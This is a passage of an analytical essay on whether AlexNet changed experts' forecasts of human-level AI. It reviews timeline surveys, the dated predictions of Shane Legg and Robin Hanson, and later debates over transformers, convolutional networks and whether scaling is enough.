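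Surveys at AGI conferences offer the closest thing to a comparison of similar people before and after AlexNet. In 2009, participants at one conference expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2040 and to do Nobel-level research by 2045. In December 2012, participants at two other conferences expected HLMI by 2040. Müller and Bostrom think a machine that met their definition of HLMI would very likely be able to pass the Turing test, so the later group was probably predicting a harder achievement by the same year. That might reflect slightly more optimism, but the 2009 survey had only 21 participants, so the difference could easily be chance.

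Expectations seem to move the other way between 2013 and 2016, from 27 years ahead to 40. Much of this shift comes from a change in who answered. The most cited authors surveyed in 2013 are more comparable to the machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 than the AGI enthusiasts are, and the median among those authors was already 37 years ahead. The remaining three-year difference is small, especially since the 2013 group had only 29 authors.

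The match is still imperfect. Müller and Bostrom describe the most cited authors as older than the average academic, with many from the United States. Age probably matters little, since seniority did not predict the dates respondents gave in 2016, but region might matter a lot. Respondents with a first degree from North America expected HLMI in 74 years, compared with 30 years for those with a first degree from Asia.

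AI Impacts was surprised that the 2016 dates were later than those of earlier surveys, given how much machine learning had improved, and thought the stricter definition partly explained it. That is plausible, and the change in definition could have hidden growing optimism. If the new definition added ten years to people's answers, and the most cited authors and the 2016 respondents were otherwise alike, greater optimism would have offset seven of those years, leaving the observed increase of three. If the definition added nothing, people had become slightly less optimistic.

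Nobody measured the effect of the definition by putting both versions to similar groups of people. The 2009 poll gives a rough idea of it, because the same participants estimated dates for several achievements. They expected a machine to pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, fifteen years before one could do Nobel-level research. But the strange answers about occupations in 2016 show that a more demanding definition doesn't reliably produce a later date. The change in definition could therefore be hiding a shift of anywhere from zero to perhaps ten or fifteen years.

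The surveys could also have missed a change of mind because none of them followed the same people over time. Half of the 2016 respondents had entered their area in 2010 or later, so many of them probably had no settled professional opinion about human-level AI before AlexNet. If a researcher moved her estimate from 2100 to 2060 in 2013, and a new doctoral student who said 2090 joined the sample, these medians would not show her change.

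Experts may also have changed their minds mainly about the near future. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 achievements, including translating as well as an amateur who is fluent in both languages, and respondents gave 20 of them at least an even chance of happening within ten years. They expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. These forecasts show that respondents were not dismissive of the methods of the time. But without a similar list from 2011, we cannot tell whether they had recently become more optimistic about such tasks.

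Refusals might have biased the results as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this with three non-respondents they persuaded to reply. One gave a year 55 years later than their group's median, while the other two, both highly cited authors, gave years about 25 years earlier than their groups' medians. These answers are too far apart to show whether refusals biased the results.

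A very large shift is much harder to reconcile with the surveys. The 2016 respondents were machine learning researchers, many of whom had watched deep learning take over their field in the four years since the ImageNet contest. If AlexNet and later results had convinced most of them that human-level AI was 15 years away, their median answer would not have been 40 years, even with a demanding definition. Walsh's 2017 survey found similarly long timelines, with a median of 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts.

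### Whether progress felt faster

The 2016 survey also included a question about the pace of progress, which comes closer than any forecast date to measuring whether researchers felt that something had changed. AI Impacts gives the full wording. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest, said how many years they had spent in it, and then said whether progress in that area had been faster in the first or second half of that period.

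*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace and colleagues, reports that 67 percent of the researchers surveyed thought machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career, and 10 percent in the first. A table in the paper gives slightly different figures of 65 percent for the second half, 11 percent for the first and 24 percent for about equal. The median career length was six years.

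The question was part of an indirect way of forecasting human-level AI, which the economist Robin Hanson had used before. Respondents also estimated what fraction f of the distance to human-level performance in their area the field had covered since they started. If that took T years and the pace stays constant, the remaining time is

T × (1 − f) / f.

If someone had worked in an area for six years and thought it had covered 10 percent of the distance to human-level performance in that time, the area would need another 6 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 54 years at the same rate. This calculation gives too late a date if progress is speeding up, so it helps to know whether people thought it was.

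The 67 percent is not a reliable measure of the effect of deep learning, or even of AlexNet, because AlexNet came in the first half of the typical respondent's time in their area. Someone who answered in mid-2016 after six years in an area started in mid-2010 and reached the halfway point in mid-2013, after the Florence workshop of October 2012. The workshop falls in the second half only for people with more than about seven years in their area, and those with less than about three and a half years had not started when it took place.

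The later spread of deep learning falls in the second half for the typical respondent, but so do better object detectors, the growth in computing power, hiring by technology companies and, weeks before the survey, AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Respondents were also thinking of their own areas, which could have been speech, robotics or the theory of learning. Grace and colleagues do not give separate figures for computer vision, so the answers cannot show that image recognition made the difference.

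Researchers might have given similar answers in any decade. In a growing field, more people publish each year, and researchers who understand more of the work notice more of it. Areas where progress speeds up also attract newcomers, while people in stagnant areas leave and stop receiving AI surveys. Judging whether 67 percent is unusually high would require answers to the same question from 2006, and there seem to be none.

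Other questions measured what respondents thought had driven progress. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have advanced if one factor had grown more slowly over the past decade. Between 59 and 71 people answered for each factor.

| Change to the past decade | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% |
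| Half as much effort on training data | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |

These changes differ in size, so their order means little. But the respondents evidently thought data and computing power mattered a great deal, and AlexNet had depended on both. They gave algorithms as much credit as computing power, so they did not go as far as Hinton had in 2012.

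The people who felt progress speeding up belonged to the same sample that put human-level AI 45 years away. A researcher can believe her area has advanced faster since 2013 and still think human-level AI is a very long way off. She may also have expected the speedup, in which case she had no reason to change her forecast.

### The move between 2022 and 2023

The date in the AI Impacts series moved by about two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve or thirteen years in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. By December 2024, fourteen months after that, it had moved another five years.

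The definition stayed the same, so it cannot explain this. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the questions nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. However, the sample expanded from authors at two conferences to authors at six conferences and journals, and nearly four times as many people answered.

If half of the 2023 respondents came from the original conferences and still gave 2059 on average, the other half would have had to give about 2035 for the overall figure to reach 2047. This treats each group's date as a simple average, which is only roughly right. A 24-year gap between researchers who publish in related venues is possible but would be surprising.

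A change in the regional mix could also have contributed to the drop, because researchers educated in Asia expected HLMI much earlier than those educated in North America. The gap was 44 years in 2016, when about a quarter of respondents had studied in North America. Replacing all of them with researchers educated in Asia would have moved the average by about 0.25 × 44 = 11 years, slightly less than the drop, and a complete replacement certainly did not happen in fourteen months.

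The 2023 and 2024 surveys both recruited from six venues, so the earlier arrival date forecast in the 2024 survey suggests that optimism was still growing even without a wider sample. Changes in who replied could also have contributed, since only about 10 percent of the 19,874 invitations received a reply. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

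Most of the shift between 2022 and 2023 was therefore probably a real change of opinion. AI Impacts calls the time between the two surveys eventful, and OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT during that time. The dates don't show what persuaded people, but they fit the sudden improvement in language models much better than they fit an image contest eleven years earlier.

The 2023 result also indicates that experts sometimes revise their dates quickly and that a survey of this kind can detect the change. This weakens one explanation for the earlier lack of movement, which is that experts always repeat a conventional date whatever happens in their field. If they did, no survey could have detected the effect of AlexNet. A similar series that started in 2010 would probably have shown a twelve-year shift after AlexNet if one had occurred.

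Even so, the 2047 and 2042 dates are much less reliable than they look. The date for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024, but it was still more than half a century later than the date for HLMI. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of a single year. In its summary, which covers both tasks and occupations, experts give full automation a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

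## Dated predictions by individual forecasters

A survey median can move because different people answered, and it can stay still while respondents change their minds in opposite directions. Comparing two forecasts by the same person avoids both problems. The forecaster's temperament and idea of human-level AI are probably much the same both times, so a different predicted date is more likely to reflect a change of opinion.

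Following the same people also makes a small sample go further. If people's dates have a standard deviation of σ, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, the average change among n people has a standard error of

√(2σ²(1 − ρ) / n).

The correlation ρ between answers in the first and second surveys is zero when the surveys use two separate groups. If ρ is 0.8 when the same people answer both, which is only a guess, following 49 people measures the average change as precisely as surveying two separate groups of 245 each.

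Hardly anyone has surveyed the same AI forecasters twice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a survey that recontacted respondents to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers three years later, which to its authors' knowledge had not been done before, and matched the answers of 49 of them. Both surveys took place well after AlexNet, so they cannot show how it changed expectations.

The only such evidence for 2012 comes from people who published dates on their own initiative, before a contest made those dates interesting. They had little to gain by doing so. Legg (2009) wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that most researchers he knew who were interested in AGI avoided the term in their papers for fear that colleagues would think them cranks.

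### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg was a researcher at University College London before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of each year.

| When | Forecast for roughly human-level AI |
|---|---|
| 1999 to 2009 | About 2025 |
| December 2009 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028, 90 percent range 2018 to 2036 |
| December 2010 | Same most likely year and mean |
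| 2011, in an interview | 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028, 90 percent by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | Same most likely year and mean as in 2009 |

Legg wrote that he had not become more pessimistic when he moved his estimate from 2025 to 2028. He had tried to quantify his beliefs more systematically, and the probability he gave to the 2030s pulled the mean above his most likely year.

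Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach 10¹⁸ calculations per second by 2020, so he thought the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He took encouragement from neuroscience, because the brain seemed to learn from rewards by a method that machine learning researchers already knew. He called the cortex the "really tough nut to crack", but guessed that within ten years some technique would do what the cortex does in an AI system. He listed deep belief networks, a kind of many-layered neural network, as the first candidate. He had also read that graphics cards trained such networks about a hundred times faster.

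In a comment under the post, Carl Shulman objected that to justify a 90 percent range of only 18 years, Legg needed to explain why equally well-informed people disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT as someone who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI gave roughly similar estimates, but conceded that they were quite likely a biased selection.

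By the end of 2011, Cireşan's group in Lugano had won the Chinese character and traffic sign contests. Legg had probably heard about the wins, since four members of DeepMind had worked at the same laboratory, but he left his predicted date unchanged.

He may still have been impressed. People should revise a forecast only when something surprises them, and Legg had already counted on learned, many-layered systems doing the cortex's job by about 2019. Programs that learned to recognise signs and characters were the sort of thing that had to appear along the way. In his post of 31 December 2011 he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned. (DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could caption pictures, chat and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022, about three years late.)

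The milestone he gave in the 2011 interview also involved games rather than an image contest. He said human-level AI would be getting close when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and apply what it had learned in one game to another.

One person's forecasts contain noise too. Legg described his as log-normal, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. If the curve starts at the beginning of 2012, his most likely year is 13 years away and his mean 16, so

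exp(μ − σ²) = 13 and exp(μ + σ²/2) = 16,

where μ and σ set the curve's position and width. These give σ ≈ 0.37 and μ ≈ 2.70, and therefore a 10 percent chance by 2021, 50 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2036. The interview had 2018, 2028 and 2050. The middle dates agree closely, but the last ones are 14 years apart, although Legg gave both forecasts in the same year. A large shift in his central date would have been visible. A shift in how seriously he took the chance of a long delay might not have been.

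AlexNet does not seem to have changed Legg's prediction either. He later told TIME that he still had not changed his mind about 2028. He also said he had made that prediction more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, but according to his blog, he predicted 2025 until he recalculated in 2009. This memory slip is harmless, but it shows why dated posts are better evidence than later recollections.

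### Robin Hanson's poll

The economist Robin Hanson had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. In August 2012, two months before the Florence workshop, he attended a conference on uncertainty in AI and wrote *AI Progress Estimate*. He estimated that, at least in the areas he knew best, the field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. At that pace, the remaining 90 to 95 percent would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

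Hanson was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges considered 26.7 percent of its sentences true, and 7.9 percent relevant to something important in the video. He called this "actually pretty impressive", which gives a sense of what a former AI researcher expected from computer vision just before AlexNet.

Over the next five years he put the same question to experts he met. He told them to judge their field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, since anyone looking back can define a field around whatever happened to succeed. These are the answers that mention whether progress had changed speed:

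| When | Who and what field | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Hanson and others, probability in AI | 5–10% | No acceleration |
| October 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 5% | No acceleration |
| December 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | No acceleration |
| May 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
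| September 2014 | Timothy Meese, early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| January 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| July 2015 | David Kelley, big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
| April 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | Faster in the last five years |
| July 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | Faster in the last five years |

Nobody in 2012 had noticed an acceleration, but four of the six later respondents had, and three of them dated it to roughly 2011 or afterwards. That fits the spread of deep learning. (The summary at the top of AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) says that only one person saw acceleration, but the table below it lists four. The summary was true when AI Impacts first published it.)

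The pattern is weak evidence at best. If the four reports of acceleration were scattered at random among the nine answers, all four would come after 2012 about 1 time in 8. Different people from different fields answered each time, and none of them worked on object recognition. The poll therefore has the same weakness as the larger surveys, with far fewer respondents.

The answers also varied widely between fields. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability twenty years earlier, while Wendy Hall put progress in computer-assisted training at less than 1 percent. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, said in a report on AI timelines updated in 2016 that by the time a machine matches people at the last occupation on any list, it will probably be vastly better than them at many of the others. A single date for "human-level AI" therefore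 depends heavily on the slowest field, and image recognition could improve quickly without changing that date.

Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that the answers Hanson collected implied a wait of more than a century, while surveys that asked directly for a date gave thirty or forty years. One possible explanation she offered was that his small sample happened to draw on slow fields or people who were hard to impress.

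### Hanson after deep learning

Hanson's opinion is the best before-and-after evidence from his poll, because he kept returning to the subject. In December 2016 he argued in *This AI Boom Will Also Bust* that deep learning was like an invention that improves only the largest pipes. Such an invention allows dramatic demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes is in small ones. Similarly, he thought most firms that wanted advanced machine learning really needed to tidy up their records and then use linear regression (fitting a straight line to data).

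He was arguing against forecasts such as Frey and Osborne's, which put 47 percent of American jobs at risk from computers, perhaps within a decade or two. He wrote that if a change that large had begun, firms should already be having extraordinary success with the new methods. He had heard that most attempts to use them in the most valuable areas did worse than the old methods, though he more or less admitted that this was hearsay. His argument concerned the methods' commercial value, so it was compatible with the view that AlexNet had transformed image recognition.

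Earlier that year Hanson had bet on a related belief. The writer Calum Chace had written in a book that Geoffrey Hinton expected machines to show common sense within a decade of May 2015. Hanson offered odds of 50 to 1 against this happening by 23 July 2026. According to Chace, Hanson would pay $5,000 if Hinton was right and receive $100 if Hinton was wrong. Those odds favour Chace if the chance of Hinton being right is above 100 / 5,100, or about 2 percent, so we can infer how confident Hanson was from the bet, but very little about Chace. The bet also cannot show that AlexNet changed Hinton's mind, because we would need a similar forecast from him before 2012 for comparison. The deadline has now passed, but neither Hanson nor Chace seems to have announced the result.

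Legg's and Hanson's forecasts differed by most of a century in 2012, and the success of deep learning did not narrow the gap. In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

These two forecasters are a tiny and atypical sample. Both had worked out a detailed argument for their date and defended it in public, which gave them a reason to interpret new results as supporting it. A vision researcher who had never thought much about human-level AI might have changed their expectations more readily.

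### How reliable the forecasts were

The first systematic study of such predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI*, appeared in 2012, the same year as AlexNet. It used a collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which included a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

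The predictions often differed by fifty years, but many clustered around the same distance into the future. Of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala collected, 21 of the 62 they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which contradicts a popular theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying of old age.

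Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor predictions, because experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A person forecasting human-level AI has neither advantage. The ImageNet challenge gave vision researchers yearly feedback on error rates, but not on forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive.

They also distinguish progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs new insights, which is much harder to predict. Much of AlexNet's success came from more data and faster chips, and it introduced few new ideas. In 2012, a forecaster who thought only grind remained could reasonably have started predicting human-level AI sooner, but one who thought it still needed several unknown ideas had much less reason to.

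Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of a model or argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with Grace.

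Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who made them. Among AGI researchers, 54 percent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. The data are very sparse, but enthusiasts seem to have been the most likely to say "about twenty years".

Forecasts stated as a number of years away can distort before-and-after comparisons. Someone who says "twenty years" in 2010 and again in 2014 has moved the predicted date from 2030 to 2034 without learning anything. Legg kept 2025 as his most likely year, which was 26 years away in 1999 and 13 years away at the end of 2011.

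### Whether progress comes in jumps

Hanson also had a long-running disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. Around 2008 they argued on a shared blog about whether AI would advance in a few large steps or many small ones, so both had taken a position before AlexNet.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question a decade later, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program. Yudkowsky pointed out that it used nothing people knew about Go, learned very quickly, and played better than its predecessors. He took this as strong evidence against Hanson's picture of slow, accumulating progress. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one big earthquake, should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He argued that in most fields, most of the value comes from many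 small innovations.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky seems to have published a forecast for the 2012 ImageNet challenge, so their expectations have to be inferred from their general views. Hanson's view suggests another gain of a few percentage points, with a small chance of something much larger. Yudkowsky's gives more weight to a sudden leap when a new method replaces an old one, but does not specify the year or the contest. A lead of ten points is possible on both views and more likely on Yudkowsky's.

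How much AlexNet's result favours Yudkowsky over Hanson depends on why people are discussing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jump as large as AlexNet's has a 10 percent chance of happening on any given benchmark if Hanson is right and a 30 percent chance if Yudkowsky is. If they had agreed in advance to watch ImageNet, the result would have tripled the odds in Yudkowsky's favour. But people discuss AlexNet because it was a jump. Among 50 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such jump is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 percent, even if Hanson is right, so finding one somewhere barely favours either side.

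Hanson proposed comparing how concentrated citations are in different fields, a test that does not depend on picking out famous cases. If machine learning advances in larger lumps than other fields, its citations should be more heavily concentrated on a few papers. He expected no large difference, because citations follow nearly the same distribution in most fields. He also noted that the test could fail if citations reflect only how a paper ranks within its field. The most important paper of the year would then collect about the same share of citations whether it was a small improvement or AlexNet.

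## Whether the change in belief lasted

A vision researcher whom AlexNet persuaded in 2012 could have concluded both that computers should learn visual features from data, instead of using features that people had designed, and that convolution was the best way to learn them. AlexNet learned its features with convolution, so researchers could not use its score to test the two ideas separately. Since 2020 they have done so by building networks that learn features with hardly any convolution.

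### Images cut into patches

The convolutional network's main rival is the transformer, a design from 2017 for translating text, which later became the basis of large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. At Google, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to photographs with as few changes as possible. Their vision transformer works roughly like this:

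1. It cuts the image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 224² / 16² = 196 patches.
2. It turns the 768 colour values in each patch (16 × 16 × 3) into a list of numbers, using learned weights. From here on it treats the patches as a language model treats the words of a sentence.
3. It adds learned numbers that mark each patch's position.
4. In every layer, each patch collects information from all the others. For patch i, the network calculates a weight aᵢⱼ for how relevant patch j is, and then the sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information in patch j and the weights add up to 1.
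5. An extra entry in the list, which belongs to no patch, collects information in the same way, and the network uses it to choose a category.

Cutting the image into patches reduces the computation needed. Comparing 196 patches with one another takes about 38,000 comparisons per layer, whereas comparing every pixel with every other would take 2.5 billion.

The first layer of a convolutional network combines only nearby pixels, while the first layer of a transformer can relate opposite corners of a photograph. But the transformer has to learn that neighbouring patches are related. The numbers it uses to represent each patch's position contain no information about the layout when training starts, so it would learn just as well if the patches of every image were shuffled in the same way. In 2003, Simard and colleagues made the same point about ordinary networks and scrambled pixels to argue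 for convolution.

On a modest amount of data, the argument still held. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on the ImageNet challenge's 1.3 million images, without strong measures against overfitting, they scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. The result changed when the team first trained them on JFT, a Google collection of 303 million images. The next table gives the share of ImageNet photographs that each network labelled correctly with a single guess, and the cost of the first round of training. (A core-day is one core of Google's AI chip running for a day.)

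| Network | Design | Accuracy | Core-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | Transformer | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 87.76% | 680 |
| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 88.4–88.5% | 12,300 |
| BiT-L | Convolutional | 87.54% | 9,900 |

The best transformer led the best convolutional network by no more than 0.15 percentage points, compared with AlexNet's lead of almost ten. But the transformer ViT-L/16 needed only about a fifteenth of the computing to score about the same as the convolutional network BiT-L when both trained on the same images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues caution that the training schedule and other settings also affect the amount of computing needed, so the design may not account for the whole difference. The best result was also hard for outsiders to repeat because it relied on JFT, a private dataset.

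"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". An inductive bias is an assumption built into a method, such as convolution's assumption that nearby pixels matter most to one another. That assumption is also hand-designed, though it is far less detailed than SIFT. With enough images, a network could apparently learn it too, which extends the 2012 lesson that learned features can outperform hand-designed ones.

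### The convolutional reply

Vision transformers soon replaced convolutional networks as the best image classifiers, according to *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022). But plain vision transformers were hard to use for tasks that need large, detailed images, such as object detection, because doubling an image's width and height gives four times as many patches and therefore sixteen times as many comparisons between them. A popular variant, the Swin Transformer, solved this by comparing patches only within local windows. Liu and colleagues found it almost ironic that so much work on transformers had gone into bringing back what convolution already did.

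They also suspected that the usual comparisons were unfair, because the transformers had newer training methods as well as a newer design. To check, they changed ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network from the previous decade, step by step to resemble a small Swin Transformer, keeping the amount of computation roughly constant.

| Version | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.1% |
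| The same network with newer training methods | 78.8% |
| Layers redistributed, and the image cut into 4 × 4 patches at the start | 79.5% |
| Each filter reads only one of the previous layer's maps, and there are more maps | 80.5% |
| Blocks rearranged, with filters of 7 × 7 instead of 3 × 3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions and fewer steps that rescale the numbers | 81.4% |

The last version scored slightly higher than the Swin Transformer it imitated. About half of the 5.3-point gain came from training alone, before Liu and colleagues changed the design. They named the finished family of networks ConvNeXt, and its best version scored 87.8 percent on ImageNet. The family also beat Swin Transformers at detecting objects and at dividing scenes into parts. These wins are more convincing than the ImageNet result, because Liu and colleagues had chosen most of the changes by their effect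 on ImageNet scores, which could have favoured ConvNeXt on that test.

Neither convolutional networks nor transformers have since proved better in every case. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which convolutional networks do better with limited data and transformers commonly do better with plenty. By September 2026, researchers choosing a vision network could also use hybrids of the two, designs based on neither convolution nor attention (the transformer's weighted comparisons), and state-space models, which process an image as a sequence with less computation. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) lists all of these and notes that researchers usually compare them on ImageNet classification, the same benchmark used for AlexNet in 2012.

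All of these networks learn their features from data, and nobody in this debate is proposing a return to SIFT or HOG. *VisionHOPE* (2026), which proposes another design, criticises existing ones for learning too little, because what they have learned stays fixed once training ends. People still do plenty of design work, but as Liu and colleagues put it, the field moved from engineering features to designing networks. The belief that features should be learned, which AlexNet did most to spread in computer vision, has lasted, while belief in convolution has weakened to the view that it is one good option among several.

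### Language researchers in 2022

Opinions about how far deep learning can go have been much less settled. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, the published results cover the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5 percent of everyone who had. Americans were over-represented, and 37 percent of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

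The survey asked language researchers to agree or disagree with a series of statements. They could decline to take a side, but there was no neutral option. One statement was that scaling up established techniques, with the data and computing power that might exist this century, would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17 percent agreed. Respondents had guessed, on average, that 47 percent of their colleagues would, which was the largest error in the survey.

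The statement is very strong, since even someone who expected scaling to solve all but one of the important problems would have to disagree. It also refers to "established existing techniques", so anyone who expected a new kind of neural network to solve these problems would disagree too.

The same respondents were much more favorable to deep learning in other answers. Some 57 percent agreed that recent large models were "significant steps toward the development of AGI", a term that Michael and colleagues deliberately left respondents to define. Even if that 57 percent included everyone who believed in scaling, about 40 percent of respondents thought the models were significant steps toward AGI but that scaling up existing techniques would not solve everything in their own field.

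The dispute over hand-designed features also continued. Half of respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51 percent thought the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. This surprised Michael and colleagues because the most-cited systems of the time used almost none of these. Ten years after AlexNet, many language researchers did not expect learned features to be enough for their field, even though vision researchers had accepted them long before.

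### The AAAI survey of 2025

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by a panel of 24 researchers. For the report, AAAI (2025) also surveyed the wider community and got 475 responses, 67 percent from academics and 19 percent from corporate researchers. Just over half of the respondents were in North America. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the result that received the most attention, which is that 76 percent thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

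That figure may come from considerably fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 percent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the figure comes from about 150 to 260 people and has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points. It would still be a large majority, at least among the kind of people who responded.

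Another much-quoted result is weaker than it sounds because it comes from only part of the survey's respondents. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, over 60 percent of researchers believed a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning built from explicit rules and logic. In AAAI's report, the figure is 61.8 percent of those who answered the reasoning questions, about 160 people or a third of all respondents. Most who answered these questions also said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they were probably more interested in symbolic methods than other respondents.

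Doubting that scaling will be enough is different from rejecting deep learning. The 76 percent who expressed that doubt in answer to the AAAI question could include both people who think AGI will be a neural network with a better memory, trained in a way nobody has invented yet, and people who think neural networks are a dead end. Few respondents seem to have wanted to abandon learning, however, since 76.9 percent of those who answered the reasoning questions considered it very important to integrate learning with reasoning.

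The AAAI result also doesn't show that AlexNet's influence had worn off. In November 2012 Hinton said that neural networks needed only to get bigger and faster, but hardly anyone else at the time is on record as agreeing with him. Nobody seems to have asked researchers AAAI's question in 2013, so the 76 percent could be a rise, a fall or no change since then.

### A poll from October 2026

The most recent poll on the subject is a small online survey of 103 people who had written AI papers, which the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article from Playtech, reports the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for.

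Reaching AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough according to 52.4 percent of respondents, while 19.4 percent said current methods were enough and 26.2 percent said they might be. With 103 respondents, the margin of error on the first figure is nearly ten points, so that figure is hard to distinguish from an even split.

The share of doubters was 76 percent in AAAI's poll and 52 percent in Cybernews's a year and a half later, but these results are compatible with a large change in opinion or none, because Cybernews offered "might be enough" as an answer. If it had made people choose between likely and unlikely, and everyone who said "might" had chosen unlikely, its share of doubters would have been 79 percent.

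In Playtech's survey, 22.3 percent of respondents said AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. In total, 66 percent thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52.4 percent thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 18 percent must have held both views. Some researchers evidently think that current deep learning is not enough but that what is missing will be found soon.

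O'Donovan and colleagues also published a survey in 2026, but its 4,260 respondents answered in June and July 2024. They did not set out to collect forecasts, and they argue that surveys which ask researchers for predictions hide how uncertain and varied those researchers' opinions are. Their own respondents gave varied answers when asked what worried them most about AI. One named people's failure to see that it "is not intelligent", while another feared that it might replace white-collar jobs entirely.

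### Sceptics and optimists

A researcher can doubt scaling and still believe in deep learning. Yann LeCun, who had hailed AlexNet at the Florence workshop, told the news agency AFP in February 2025 that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was objecting to one way of using neural networks, which gives no reason to think he regretted anything he had said about AlexNet.

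In an October 2025 talk, Gary Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that benefit from people's readiness to see a mind behind fluent text, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He argued that the link between a model's size and its ability is only an observed trend, like Moore's law, and that it had already begun to fade. He also complained that for 25 years people had been promising that a little more data would fix the known problems next year.

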